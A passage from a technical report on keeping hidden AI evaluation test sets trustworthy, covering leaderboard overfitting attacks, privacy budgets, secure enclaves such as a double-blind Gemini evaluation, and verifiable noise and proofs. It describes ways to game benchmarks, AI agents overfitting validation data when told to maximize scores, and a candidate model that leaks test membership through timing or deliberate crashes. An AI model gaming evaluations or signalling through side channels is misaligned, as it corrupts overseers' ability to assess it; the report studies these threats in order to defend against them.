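Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with an attack in which a contestant submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. On 4,000 yes-or-no labels, 500 random submissions would produce a vote that scores about 58%, by an original calculation, though it would score only 50% on new data. In their simulations, an ordinary leaderboard became more biased as submissions accumulated. The Ladder's bias stayed within the range expected from luck alone, even though they adapted the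 attack to work better against it.

They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle, with a few swaps in the top ten, where most submissions were statistically indistinguishable from the winner. The contest showed little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does no harm, but it doesn't show that the Ladder was needed.

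*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test is small. Another problem arises when the evaluator scores models on several criteria. Allouah and Duchi prove that with a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed to track the best model grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to that logarithm, the test size needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions. With many criteria, almost any new submission can be the best on at least one, so almost every submission gets a new answer. A hospital that publishes results for ten specialties has this problem to some degree.

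The Ladder is also a poor fit for equivalence certificates because it compares each model with the best score so far, whereas the hospital compares every candidate with the same approved model. It adds no noise, so it isn't differentially private. Dwork and colleagues point out that even a short output can reveal a fact about one person, and a single exact verdict can reveal whether a suspected case is on the test. The sparse vector technique suits the hospital better because it limits the number of informative answers and adds noise to each.

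*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes a later experiment with the Ladder, in which AI research agents built models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modeling. Some agents saw exact validation scores, while others learned only whether each new model had improved on their best so far. The agents without exact scores did at least as well, so an honest developer with its own practice questions would probably lose little if the hospital reported only the verdict.

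Their guarantee is also much tighter than the original Ladder's. With 5,000 validation items and at most fifty submissions, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 points for the seventh. The later margin is wider because about 14 million histories could have led to the seventh record.

### How many questions a test set can answer

Theorists have also studied how many questions any method can answer accurately when each question may depend on earlier answers. Each question asks for an average, such as the share of patients for whom a model is right. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, a test set of n items is enough to answer a number of them exponential in n. Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no efficient algorithm can answer more than about n³ adaptive questions.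 Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered this limit to about n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. Differentially private methods already reach roughly n², so no efficient method can do much better in the worst case.

The proofs borrow a technique for catching film pirates. A studio gives every customer a copy with slightly different hidden marks, so that it can trace an illegal copy to someone who supplied it, even if several customers mixed their copies. In the proofs, the possible records are the customers and the records in the test are the pirates. The analyst asks questions that act as the marks, and accurate answers reveal which records the test contains. After identifying one record, the analyst excludes it and continues with the rest. Once the analyst knows nearly all the records in the test, they can easily find a question on which the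 test gives a badly wrong answer.

So beyond this limit an evaluator can't avoid both harms. Either the answers become inaccurate, or they reveal nearly the whole test.

These results assume that secure encryption is possible, that each record contains enough detail, and that the analyst knows the population the records came from. They matter little to the hospital, which plans to issue dozens of certificates, far fewer than 2,600 squared (about 6.8 million). In practice, they mainly show that an evaluator who wants to answer unlimited questions cannot replace the privacy budget with a clever algorithm.

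### How much overfitting happens in practice

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years with less damage than theory would suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

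The pattern of losses doesn't fit overfitting. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, and improvements on the old images should have been smaller on the new ones. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

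Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers 120 Kaggle competitions. Most of the competitions split the test images or records at random into a public part, which contestants could query, and a private part for the final ranking. They found little overfitting, typically less than one percentage point of accuracy among the best submissions. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or splits that weren't random. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable at all. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, also finds that public and private scores generally move together.

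Bertran and colleagues offer an explanation. They took strategies that agents had developed using validation scores and compressed them into 32-token prompts. New agents that saw only the prompt and the training data largely reproduced the original performance. A strategy that fits into 32 tokens can't contain many details about individual test items.

The same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. These gains mostly vanished when new agents tried to reproduce them from short prompts.

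Allouah and Duchi's attack shows that a determined developer can produce false winners on current language-model benchmarks, but not that ordinary developers do. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes other recent work in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test set, reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body. The paper also reports that tuning on the test set is common.

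The reassuring evidence comes mainly from researchers and contestants who were trying to build good models. A developer whose sales depend on a certificate has more reason to keep submitting models in the hope that one passes by chance. Inflated scores also affect a certificate more than a ranking, because a certificate depends on a fixed threshold. An inflation of one point hardly matters on a leaderboard where every model gains it, but it is a third of the hospital's margin. The evidence also doesn't address leakage, since rankings can stay correct for ten years while the scores reveal more and more about the test items.

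### Limits, corrections and fresh cases

The simplest remedy is to limit submissions, but a daily limit only slows an attacker down. Kaggle allowed five queries a day in the contest that Whitehill attacked, and he still recovered every label before the deadline. The hospital needs a lifetime limit for each set of cases, and a privacy budget provides one.

The limit also has to cover everyone who might share results. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test set the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. Two subsidiaries of the same developer should therefore share one limit. The hospital has to add up the privacy loss across all developers, since it can't stop them from comparing results.

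Correcting the error rate for repeated attempts limits the chance that a model passes by luck, but it doesn't reduce leakage. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing the total error rate among future attempts in advance. The hospital might allow 2.5% for a developer's first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each one after that, so the total never exceeds 5%. With noise of 0.3 points and a discordance rate of one in five, a model that truly matches would have an 80% chance of passing on the first attempt and 22% on the fifth. This gives developers a reason to test their models thoroughly before they submit.

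Whether separate products should share one error rate is a matter of judgment. If fifty developers each submit one model exactly at the margin, about two or three will pass wrongly even if every test is valid. The hospital may accept that, or it may want to control the share of its certificates that are wrong. Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues warn that existing methods for controlling this share don't directly apply when an analyst chooses hypotheses interactively, and propose alternatives in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016).

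Only fresh cases reduce both harms without weakening the test. Suppose the hospital replaces 260 of its 2,600 cases after every certificate, so that each case is used in ten certificates. With Laplace noise of 0.3 points, the total privacy loss for each case is ε = 3.6, no matter how many certificates the hospital eventually issues. Fifty certificates would require 15,340 cases, compared with 130,000 if the hospital wrote a new test each time. Splitting the existing cases into five tests of 520 wouldn't save work, because with a discordance rate of one in five, the interval would be wider than the three-point margin.

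New cases can change the meaning of the margin. By the CIFAR-10 figures, a model that trailed another by two points on the old images would trail it by about 3.4 on the new ones, enough to turn a pass into a failure. Recht and colleagues found it very hard to recreate the original mix, even with the original instructions. They say it is better to collect a large set at the start, split it at random and keep one part hidden for years. The hospital could write several thousand cases in one project and add them to the test in random order. It would still need some recent cases as medical practice changes, and would have to reconsider the margin when it added them.

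If the questions are harmless, the item holder can publish them once they are retired, so that outsiders can check the earlier certificates. Published questions can no longer be used for certification, because a model can be trained on them. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) deliberately overfitted small versions of BART, an older language model, to public tests. One of them scored 92.0% on MMLU, compared with 80.9% for the best model on the leaderboard, and 99.9% on a set of legal questions, compared with 75.7% for the best model. Before publishing, the item holder also has to check that no retired question closely resembles one still in use.

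The hospital can't publish its retired cases, because they still describe real patients. Retiring a case also doesn't restore the patient's privacy. The old certificates remain public, so if the hospital later writes a new case about the same patient, the privacy loss from that case adds to the earlier loss.

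## Keeping the items hidden while the model answers them

A differentially private verdict can't hide the cases from the developer if the developer's server has already logged them. A secure enclave lets the two models read the hospital's 2,600 cases without showing the cases to the developer or the weights to the hospital. In August 2026, Google announced that it had used one to let two outside bodies test a Gemini model on prompts that Google couldn't see.

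### How an enclave works

Ordinary encryption protects a prompt while it is stored on a disk or sent across a network. The protection ends when a model processes the prompt, because the prompt is then in the computer's memory as plain text (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*), where whoever runs the computer can read it.

The chip also encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it generates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read. A cloud company that opened the machine and inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

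The hospital also has to know which software is inside, since a program that sends every case to the developer works just as well in encrypted memory. It finds out through attestation, which Trask and colleagues describe in detail:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file changes it.
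2. The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
3. The hospital compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical file, the hospital can compute the expected hashes itself or ask someone it trusts to do so.
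4. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts its cases with a public key from the signed report. Only that enclave can decrypt them.

The hospital also supplies a random number for the chip to include in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

Matching hashes show which software is running, but not that it is safe. If the software accepts remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in after the check and change it. An enclave therefore needs an operating system with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled. Its programs must also be unable to send data anywhere the parties haven't approved.

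### When the code is secret too

If both sides can read all the code, they only need to agree on it. For example, two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer could each send their bank balance to an enclave that runs a short public program, reports who has more, and erases everything.

A model evaluation is harder because the code itself contains secrets. The developer doesn't want to reveal how it runs its model, and the hospital may not want to reveal how it scores the answers. Trask and colleagues address this by breaking the code down into small standard operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Each side may hide parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only approved operations. None of these operations can reach the network, so the hospital knows the hidden code can't send the cases out, even though it can't tell how the model works.

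### The Gemini pilot

Google DeepMind presented the pilot in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that had been generally available for about a year. The two evaluators were AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI companies, and Singapore's AI safety institute. Another nonprofit, OpenMined, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides.

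AVERI took its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the organization MLCommons. No model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The evaluation followed this procedure:

1. Google prepared the model's weights and the code to run them, and AVERI prepared the prompts.
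2. An enclave started in Google Cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and one Nvidia H100 graphics chip in confidential mode. Whoever launches an enclave pays for it and can switch it off, but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side asked for the signed hashes and checked them.
4. Each side uploaded its code and secret files in encrypted form. PySyft also lets the parties exchange fake versions first, so that they can write compatible code.
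5. Each side reviewed the other's code, which could contain redactions, and approved the run. PySyft runs nothing until both have approved.
6. Gemini answered the prompts inside the enclave.
7. AVERI decrypted the prompts and replies, and its staff graded them.

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google received a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few numbers, and nobody published a safety score.

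In the second run, Singapore's institute tested the same model on its own private set of harmful-content prompts. Trask and colleagues say little more about this run and give no results. Google could not see the prompts or the replies in either run, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Trask and colleagues don't report a price or a running time for either run. They put the slowdown from the enclave at under 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, not the pilot. The larger burden was staff time for legal agreements and code review. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, said AVERI took no payment for the work.

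An earlier rehearsal with public files gives a better idea of the timing. OpenMined ran it in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

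### How far the pilot's protection went

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The checking program could not cover all of the code, because Gemini depends on proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering to replace. AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it. The source code of Google's enclave operating system is public, but outsiders can't build an identical copy because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

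Google was therefore the model's owner, the cloud provider and part of the checking process. An enclave normally keeps data from the cloud provider unless that provider colludes with the chip maker. Here Google had also supplied code that no outsider had fully inspected, so it might have been able to read the prompts without the chip maker's help. The pilot still protected the prompts far better than an ordinary API would have, because someone at Google would have had to plan to steal them.

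The hospital could avoid much of this problem by renting the enclave from a cloud company with no stake in the model, and by checking the chip makers' signatures itself. It could also put the enclave in its own building, behind a network it controls. This would make it harder for even uninspected code to send the cases out, but the developer would have to trust the hardware to resist someone with physical access to it.

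The pilot also fitted on one graphics chip, and the largest models need many. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe a test by the think tank Pour Demain that ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight graphics chips. For ordinary use, the enclave made the model 6.7% slower. It made the model 33% slower when the auditors used a tool that copies out the model's internal activity, because encryption slows the traffic between the processor and the graphics chips, and the tool creates much more of that traffic. (McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote for Tinfoil, the company whose enclaves Pour Demain used.)

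The hospital needs only the answers, so the smaller figure applies. If each model takes ten seconds per case and answers the cases one at a time, the whole test takes about 14 hours, and the enclave adds about another hour.

### What the alternatives cost

Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE, a system that supports five ways of testing a model on private items. They timed three of these on the same type of graphics chip. The times below are for the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

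| Arrangement | Who else can read the cases | Who else can read the weights | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Developer | Nobody | Not measured |
| Item holder runs the model | Nobody | Item holder | Not measured |
| Trusted third party | Third party | Third party | 0.053 seconds |
| Secure enclave | Nobody, if it holds | Nobody, if it holds | 0.054 seconds |
| Cryptographic computation | Nobody | Nobody | 12.3 seconds |

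Llama 2 ran about 1% slower in the enclave than on the unprotected machine. The slowdown reached 18% for BERT, a much smaller model that takes under two milliseconds per question. Each figure is an average of only ten runs, so the small differences are imprecise.

**Cryptographic computation.** The hospital and the developer could each keep their own data and compute the result jointly by exchanging random-looking messages. Neither would learn anything except the result, and neither would have to trust a chip maker. But this was about 230 times slower than the unprotected machine, and testing Llama 2 on 5,153 passages required sending 199,000 gigabytes between the two computers, or about 39 gigabytes per passage.

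Rajore and colleagues used a very fast, 24-gigabit-per-second link. Over a one-gigabit-per-second link, sending the data for 2,600 cases and two models would take about 19 days. That estimate is for answers as short as those in the benchmark, where the model only has to give the last word of a passage. Longer answers would take more time, because a model writes them one token at a time and each token requires more computation and messages.

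The version they timed also assumes that the hospital knows the model's architecture, which a secretive developer won't agree to. It assumes too that both sides follow the protocol honestly, which a developer trying to cheat won't do. Other versions drop this assumption, and Rajore and colleagues expect the amount of data to keep falling. For now, the method is realistic for small models such as BERT, which took 1.3 seconds per sentence.

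Using **a trusted third party** adds no computing time, but one organization has to hold both sides' secrets. NIST is setting up such a service, in which developers can volunteer models for testing on hidden data in NIST's sealed environment. The first three tasks involve image analysis. A separate collaboration between NIST and OpenMined will run evaluations with PySyft. However, owners of the most valuable models may refuse to hand over their weights. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

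**Running the model at the hospital.** If the weights are public, the hospital can download both models and disconnect the machine from the internet, so it needs no enclave. This option costs the least and protects the cases best. A developer with secret weights might still agree, under contract, to let the hospital run its model. MLCommons's MedPerf platform already tests medical models on data that never leaves the hospitals. It has also tested encrypted medical imaging models inside Google's enclaves.

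Some companies now sell private inference, which runs models in enclaves so that even the company can't read a customer's prompts. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, announced such a service in September 2026. It plans to publish the software so that auditors can check that the software doesn't log or export data. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference too, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

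The hospital could use a service like this to collect answers from both models, then score them and add the noise on its own computers. The two sides wouldn't need to negotiate code for every test. But both the approved model and the compressed one would have to be available through the service, and the developer and the public would have to trust the hospital to do the scoring and add the noise correctly.

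### What everyone still has to trust

With an enclave, the hospital has to trust fewer people, but they still include the chip makers. If their signing keys leaked, someone could forge an attestation report for a machine that protects nothing. The lowest layers of software on the chip are also closed, so outsiders can't rebuild and check them. Trask and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that every customer's chip runs the same closed software, so a cloud operator can't change it to target one hospital.

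The hardware has had flaws as well. In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers secret data from traces such as how long a computation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Other attacks interfere with the chip while it runs, or give it false information about where data is stored in memory. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety benchmarks inside enclaves, explains that attestation helps after someone discovers such a flaw. The signed report identifies the firmware and software versions, so a hospital can refuse any machine that still has a vulnerable one. Attestation doesn't help with a flaw that only the attacker knows about, or with cases that have already leaked.

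Recent break-ins came through the surrounding software. Miller describes two companies that sold private inference and were attacked in late 2026. One had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection, and the attacker got in through a monitoring system outside the enclave. The other had never set a password on an administrative function of the program that served its models, and a second bug let an outsider reach that function. In the second case, the enclave worked as designed, but the code it ran was vulnerable.

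Volunteers had noticed parts of both problems beforehand. One group of reviewers had reported the missing password months earlier but did not find the two further flaws that made the attack possible. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed a weakness in a third company's encryption. So public code alone gives a hospital little assurance. The hospital has to pay someone competent to read the code and to check that the attested machine is the one that receives its cases.

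The developer also takes a risk, because the hospital's scoring code runs next to the weights and could be written to copy them into its results. Strictly limiting the size of the output protects well against this, since Llama 2's weights take up roughly 25 gigabytes and a published verdict only a few bytes.

### What the enclave lets out

An enclave hides the cases and the weights, but it still releases a result. If that result is an exact score, the developer can use the fake candidate described earlier to find out whether a suspected patient's case is on the test. Better hardware can't prevent this, because the score itself reveals the answer even when the enclave runs the candidate correctly and keeps every case encrypted.

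The Gemini pilot had no protection of this kind. Trask and colleagues don't describe adding noise to the results or setting a privacy budget. Their design lets the parties choose who receives a result, and in AVERI's run only AVERI could decrypt the replies. But only AVERI's own judgment limited what its report to Google could reveal about a particular prompt. A remark such as "the model gave detailed help with one type of explosive" might reveal more than a score would.

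That risk is probably small for a single report on one model, but it would grow if the same evaluator tested a new model on the same prompts every month.

*Auditor in a Box Tools for Third Party Auditing* proposes a different limit, in which a language model answers questions about private data inside an enclave and a simple filter at the exit lets out only one bit per run, such as a yes or a no. This limit holds whatever goes wrong inside the enclave.

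This is a strong defense against bulk theft. A 300-word case takes up about 14,000 bits, so nobody could copy it through a pass-or-fail verdict. But one bit is enough to reveal whether a particular patient's case is in the test, and only the noise protects against that. The hospital should therefore use both the filter and the noise.

### Putting the noise inside the enclave

The two methods fit together as follows. The design is original, and nobody has tested it.

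1. The hospital and the developer sign a plan. It fixes the hashes of both models, the scoring rule, the margin, ε, and the code for the test and the noise.
2. An enclave starts on a machine that the developer doesn't control, and both sides check the attestation.
3. The hospital uploads its 2,600 cases and the answer key. The developer uploads the approved model and the compressed one.
4. Each model answers every case in a fresh session. The developer's code receives a prompt and returns a reply, and has no other way to communicate.
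5. Code that both sides have read scores the replies and counts the gains and losses. It adds Laplace noise to their difference and their total, and runs the paired test on the noisy numbers.
6. The enclave sends the verdict to both sides at once, along with the two noisy numbers if the plan allows it. Then it shuts down, which destroys the keys.

In the earlier example, the exact counts of 273 losses and 247 gains would never leave the enclave. The hospital and the developer would see only the noisy difference and total, and the test result, which was a pass.

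The developer's code, which runs the model, has to stay separate from the code that adds the noise. If it could read or change the random numbers, a dishonest developer could cancel the noise. The hospital shouldn't be able to choose the random numbers either, since it could then decide who passes. Whether outsiders can verify that the enclave drew the noise honestly is a separate problem.

If another language model grades the answers, it has to run inside the enclave too. A developer who knows which model this is can use a copy to train its candidate to fool the grader. The hospital could keep the grader's identity secret until the developer has submitted the candidate, but the developer would then have to approve a scoring rule it hasn't fully seen.

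Some answers need a clinician to grade them. The enclave could encrypt the replies so that only the hospital can read them, as in the Gemini pilot, and the clinicians could send their grades back for the final calculation. The hospital already knows its own cases, so this doesn't reduce the patients' privacy. The clinicians would probably want to read the replies anyway, to look for dangerous mistakes. But the exact scores would then exist outside the enclave, and someone could undo the protection from the noise by carelessly showing them on a conference slide.

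### Leaks that the noise doesn't cover

The privacy guarantee covers only the published numbers. Anyone who can watch the enclave from outside may learn other things, such as how long it runs. Suppose the developer's candidate usually answers in ten seconds but writes for an hour if it recognizes the suspected patient. If that patient's case is on the test, a run that should take 14 hours takes 15, and adding noise to the score doesn't hide the extra hour.

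The hospital can prevent this by allotting the same fixed amount of time to every answer, even when the model finishes early. The enclave should release the verdict at a time fixed in advance. It also has to treat a crash as a wrong answer and continue to the next case, because otherwise a candidate could reveal the suspected patient by stopping the test. The machine's power use or network traffic might reveal similar signals, which is another reason not to let the developer host the enclave.

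Repeated runs are another danger. If the developer could secretly run the same test a hundred times at ε = 1 and average the published differences, the noise would shrink from 2.8 cases to 0.28, too little to hide a single case. The enclave's code can't reliably prevent this by counting runs, because the count is lost when someone switches the enclave off.

The hospital can count the runs itself, because the enclave's keys are lost when it shuts down and each new run requires the hospital to upload the cases again. The hospital should count every upload against the privacy budget, even if the run seems to have failed, because the developer may have received a verdict that the hospital didn't.

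## Checking a verdict computed on hidden data

Suppose a second hospital reads that the compressed model passed at a three-point margin, with a noisy loss of 0.9 points. It can redo the arithmetic from the published numbers, but it can't see the cases, the models' answers or the noise, any of which could be false. The model on sale also might not be the one that was tested. Even if the test's design is published, the hospital can't confirm that it was followed.

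### Who drew the noise

Random noise gives a dishonest analyst "plausible deniability", as Narayan, Feldman and colleagues (2015) put it in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*. An analyst who counts 47 cancer patients but wants the figure to be 150 can publish 150 and claim that the noise was +103. Nobody can refute the claim, because a Laplace distribution can produce any number.

A subtler way to cheat is to draw the noise correctly but keep redrawing it until the model passes. This works better when privacy is stronger, meaning ε is smaller. Suppose a model is exactly three points worse than the approved one and disagrees with it on a fifth of the 2,600 cases. In a calculation made for this report, ten draws instead of one raise its chance of passing from 5% to about 7% at ε = 1, and from 4% to about 27% at ε = 0.1.

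Narayan and colleagues built VerDP, a system that doesn't let the analyst choose the noise. It relies on two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment is a short string computed from a value and a secret random number. The string hides the value, but its maker can later reveal the value and the random number to show that the value hasn't changed. A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader verify that a statement is true without learning anything else.

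In VerDP, a data custodian publishes commitments to the dataset and to a random seed, then gives the dataset and seed to the analyst. A fixed formula turns the seed into a number u between 0 and 1 and multiplies ln(u) by the Laplace scale to get the noise. One more random bit sets the sign. At the hospital's scale of two cases, u = 0.3 would give noise of 2.4 cases in either direction. The analyst publishes the noisy result with a proof that it follows from the committed data and seed. For a histogram of 63,488 records, producing the proof took 32 rented machines just under two hours and cost about $128. Checking it took about one second.

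VerDP assumes that the custodian and the analyst don't collude. The hospital group is both, so it could try many seeds in private and commit to one that favors the model.

Biswas and Cormode (2022), whose paper is also called *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, solve this by having an outside checker help to make the noise:

1. The hospital chooses a list of private bits and publishes a commitment to each, with a proof that it is 0 or 1.
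2. The hospital and the checker flip one public coin for each bit. Both commit to a random number before either reveals one, and the sum decides the coin.
3. Wherever the coin comes up 1, the hospital flips its private bit.
4. The hospital adds the resulting bits to the true count and publishes the total. Readers subtract half the number of coins, which is the average of the noise.

The hospital can't bias the noise, because each bit it chooses is then flipped or left alone at random. The private bits stay hidden, so the checker can't subtract the noise, but it can still confirm the total because multiplying the commitments to several numbers gives a commitment to their sum. Several checkers can take part, and the coins are fair as long as at least one participant is honest.

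On a laptop, with a million records and 262,144 coins, each side needed about seven seconds for the proofs about the bits, and the coin flips took another five seconds. The hospital would need only about 240 coins to produce noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the amount in the earlier example of repeated certificates.

The hospital can still cheat by abandoning a run after an unlucky draw and starting again, because it learns its own noise before it publishes the total. Biswas and Cormode note that the other participants would notice and ignore the output, but the second hospital wasn't present during the run. The item holder should therefore announce every run in a public log before the coin flips begin, and the log should show any runs it never finished.

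The enclave design can use the same idea. The hospital, the developer and an outsider each commit to a random number and send it to the enclave, which combines the three into the seed for the noise. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) similarly splits the randomness between the people who report data and the server that collects it.

The code that turns the seed into noise also needs checking, and testing its output isn't enough. *GPM* (Sun and He, 2025) constructs noise that no efficient test can tell from Gaussian noise, under standard cryptographic assumptions, but that exposes the data to anyone with a secret key. The noise is undetectable only when many numbers are released at once, so the construction would not work on the hospital's two. Sun and He still conclude that nobody should rely on closed-source privacy software. The hospital could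 use public code such as that in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024), which draws whole-number Laplace noise and has a computer-checked proof of correctness. Amazon Web Services already uses it.

### Which cases were on the test

The hospital could also swap cases after seeing the results, or drop the ones that hurt a model it favors. To rule this out, it can commit to the whole test before any developer submits a candidate. It hashes each case together with its answer and a secret random number, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash remains. For 2,600 cases, that takes 12 rounds of pairing. The hospital publishes the final hash, called the root, with a date.

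It can later prove that one case was on the test by revealing that case, its random number and at most 12 other hashes. The remaining cases stay secret, and the random numbers stop anyone from confirming a guess about a case by hashing it.

The root proves that the test hasn't changed, but not that it was fair to begin with. The hospital might have run both models on the cases before committing to them. It might also have committed to two tests and later named the one that gave the result it wanted, so every root belongs in the public log. Narayan and colleagues rely on a custodian that serves many analysts and has no stake in any one result.

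The hospital could go further by writing 4,000 cases and committing to all of them. After the developer has committed to the candidate's weights, the two parties would jointly flip coins to select the 2,600 cases to use. The hospital then couldn't tailor the selection to the candidate, although the whole pool might still be biased.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an item holder could also prove facts about a committed dataset without revealing it. The hospital could prove that the test has 260 cases in each specialty, or that no patient supplied more than two cases. Readers need the second fact to trust the value of ε on the certificate.

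### Whether the score is right

A differentially private test result is worthless if someone made up the score, even if the test is sound and the noise was added correctly. South and colleagues address this with zero-knowledge proofs of the evaluation itself. They translate a model into a long list of arithmetic constraints, run it on an input, and prove that weights with a certain hash produce the resulting output.

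The developer can publish all of these proofs, which also reveals every output, or use one more proof to check the others and reveal only the accuracy. The hospital would need the second kind of proof, extended to cover the noise. This proof would show that there are cases matching this root, weights matching these two hashes and coins matching these commitments for which the noisy difference is −23 and the noisy total is 518.

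In 2024, provers were far from able to handle large models. The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 parameters, and proving each word or piece of a word took about 46 minutes. By late 2026, provers handled models more than a million times larger.

| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
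| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 seconds per inference | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports the zkLLM time, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports the figures for Sable and FlashProve. The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things. FlashProve, which Anthropic built, checks only one token per proof by default, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply.

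At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving both models' answers to 2,600 cases would cost about $330 and take five or six days on one graphics chip. Many hospitals could afford that. But a Sable proof reveals parts of the computation to whoever checks it, which can expose the prompts. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would also reveal the weights. Each certificate requires 2,600 proofs of the approved model's answers, so that model's weights would be at risk after about seven certificates.

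Sable and FlashProve also prove the computations of an integer version of the model, because floating-point results depend on the order of the additions. Converting a model to integers is a kind of compression, and Solberg's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored 1.4 and 1.6 points lower than the originals on MMLU, about half of the hospital's margin. A proof about the integer version doesn't cover the floating-point one, so the hospital would have to test the integer version and then run that same version.

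Zero-knowledge proofs also hide secrets only from whoever reads them. Whoever makes the proof needs both the weights and the cases, which the hospital and the developer want to prevent, so they would have to generate the proof inside the enclave. If the chip were flawed, the cases might leak, but the developer still couldn't forge a score. None of the systems in the table combines hidden cases, hidden weights and proven noise for a large model.

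For now, a signed record from the enclave is more practical than a proof. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes such a record for grant applications. It links the model's output to the time and to hashes of the application, the model and the scoring rubric. In April 2026, seven months before Sable, Bicakci considered that proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters took too much computation to be practical. The hospital's record would cover the whole test, since one record per case would reveal every answer. It would contain the root, both models' hashes, the scoring rule, the margin, ε and the two noisy numbers. Unlike a proof, it would require readers to trust the chip maker.

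### The case for publishing every answer

All of this is a substitute for releasing item-by-item outputs, which is simpler. Singh asks developers to release them so that outsiders can check an equivalence claim themselves, and did so for the study's own experiment, in 88 files.

There are good arguments for this. Singh could make 1,707 comparisons only because other people had published their item-by-item results, and the hospital's planning depends on the discordance rates from that study. Outsiders can also ask questions the tester never thought of. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has good overall accuracy but whose detailed results show that it works much better on white men. A proof that reveals only overall accuracy would hide that difference.

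But a private test can't release those outputs. A clinical answer usually repeats details of the case, and a successful answer to a hazardous prompt is dangerous in itself. Releasing only the shuffled results, without the text, would still let anyone add them up to get the exact score, which the noise is meant to hide.

The hospital could randomize each result before publishing it. At ε = 1, it would report the true outcome of a case (a gain, a loss or agreement) 58% of the time and each of the other two 21% of the time. We calculate that the estimated difference between the models would then have a standard error of 3.8 points, so no model could pass at a three-point margin. Adding noise once to the total instead would contribute a standard error of only 0.11 points.

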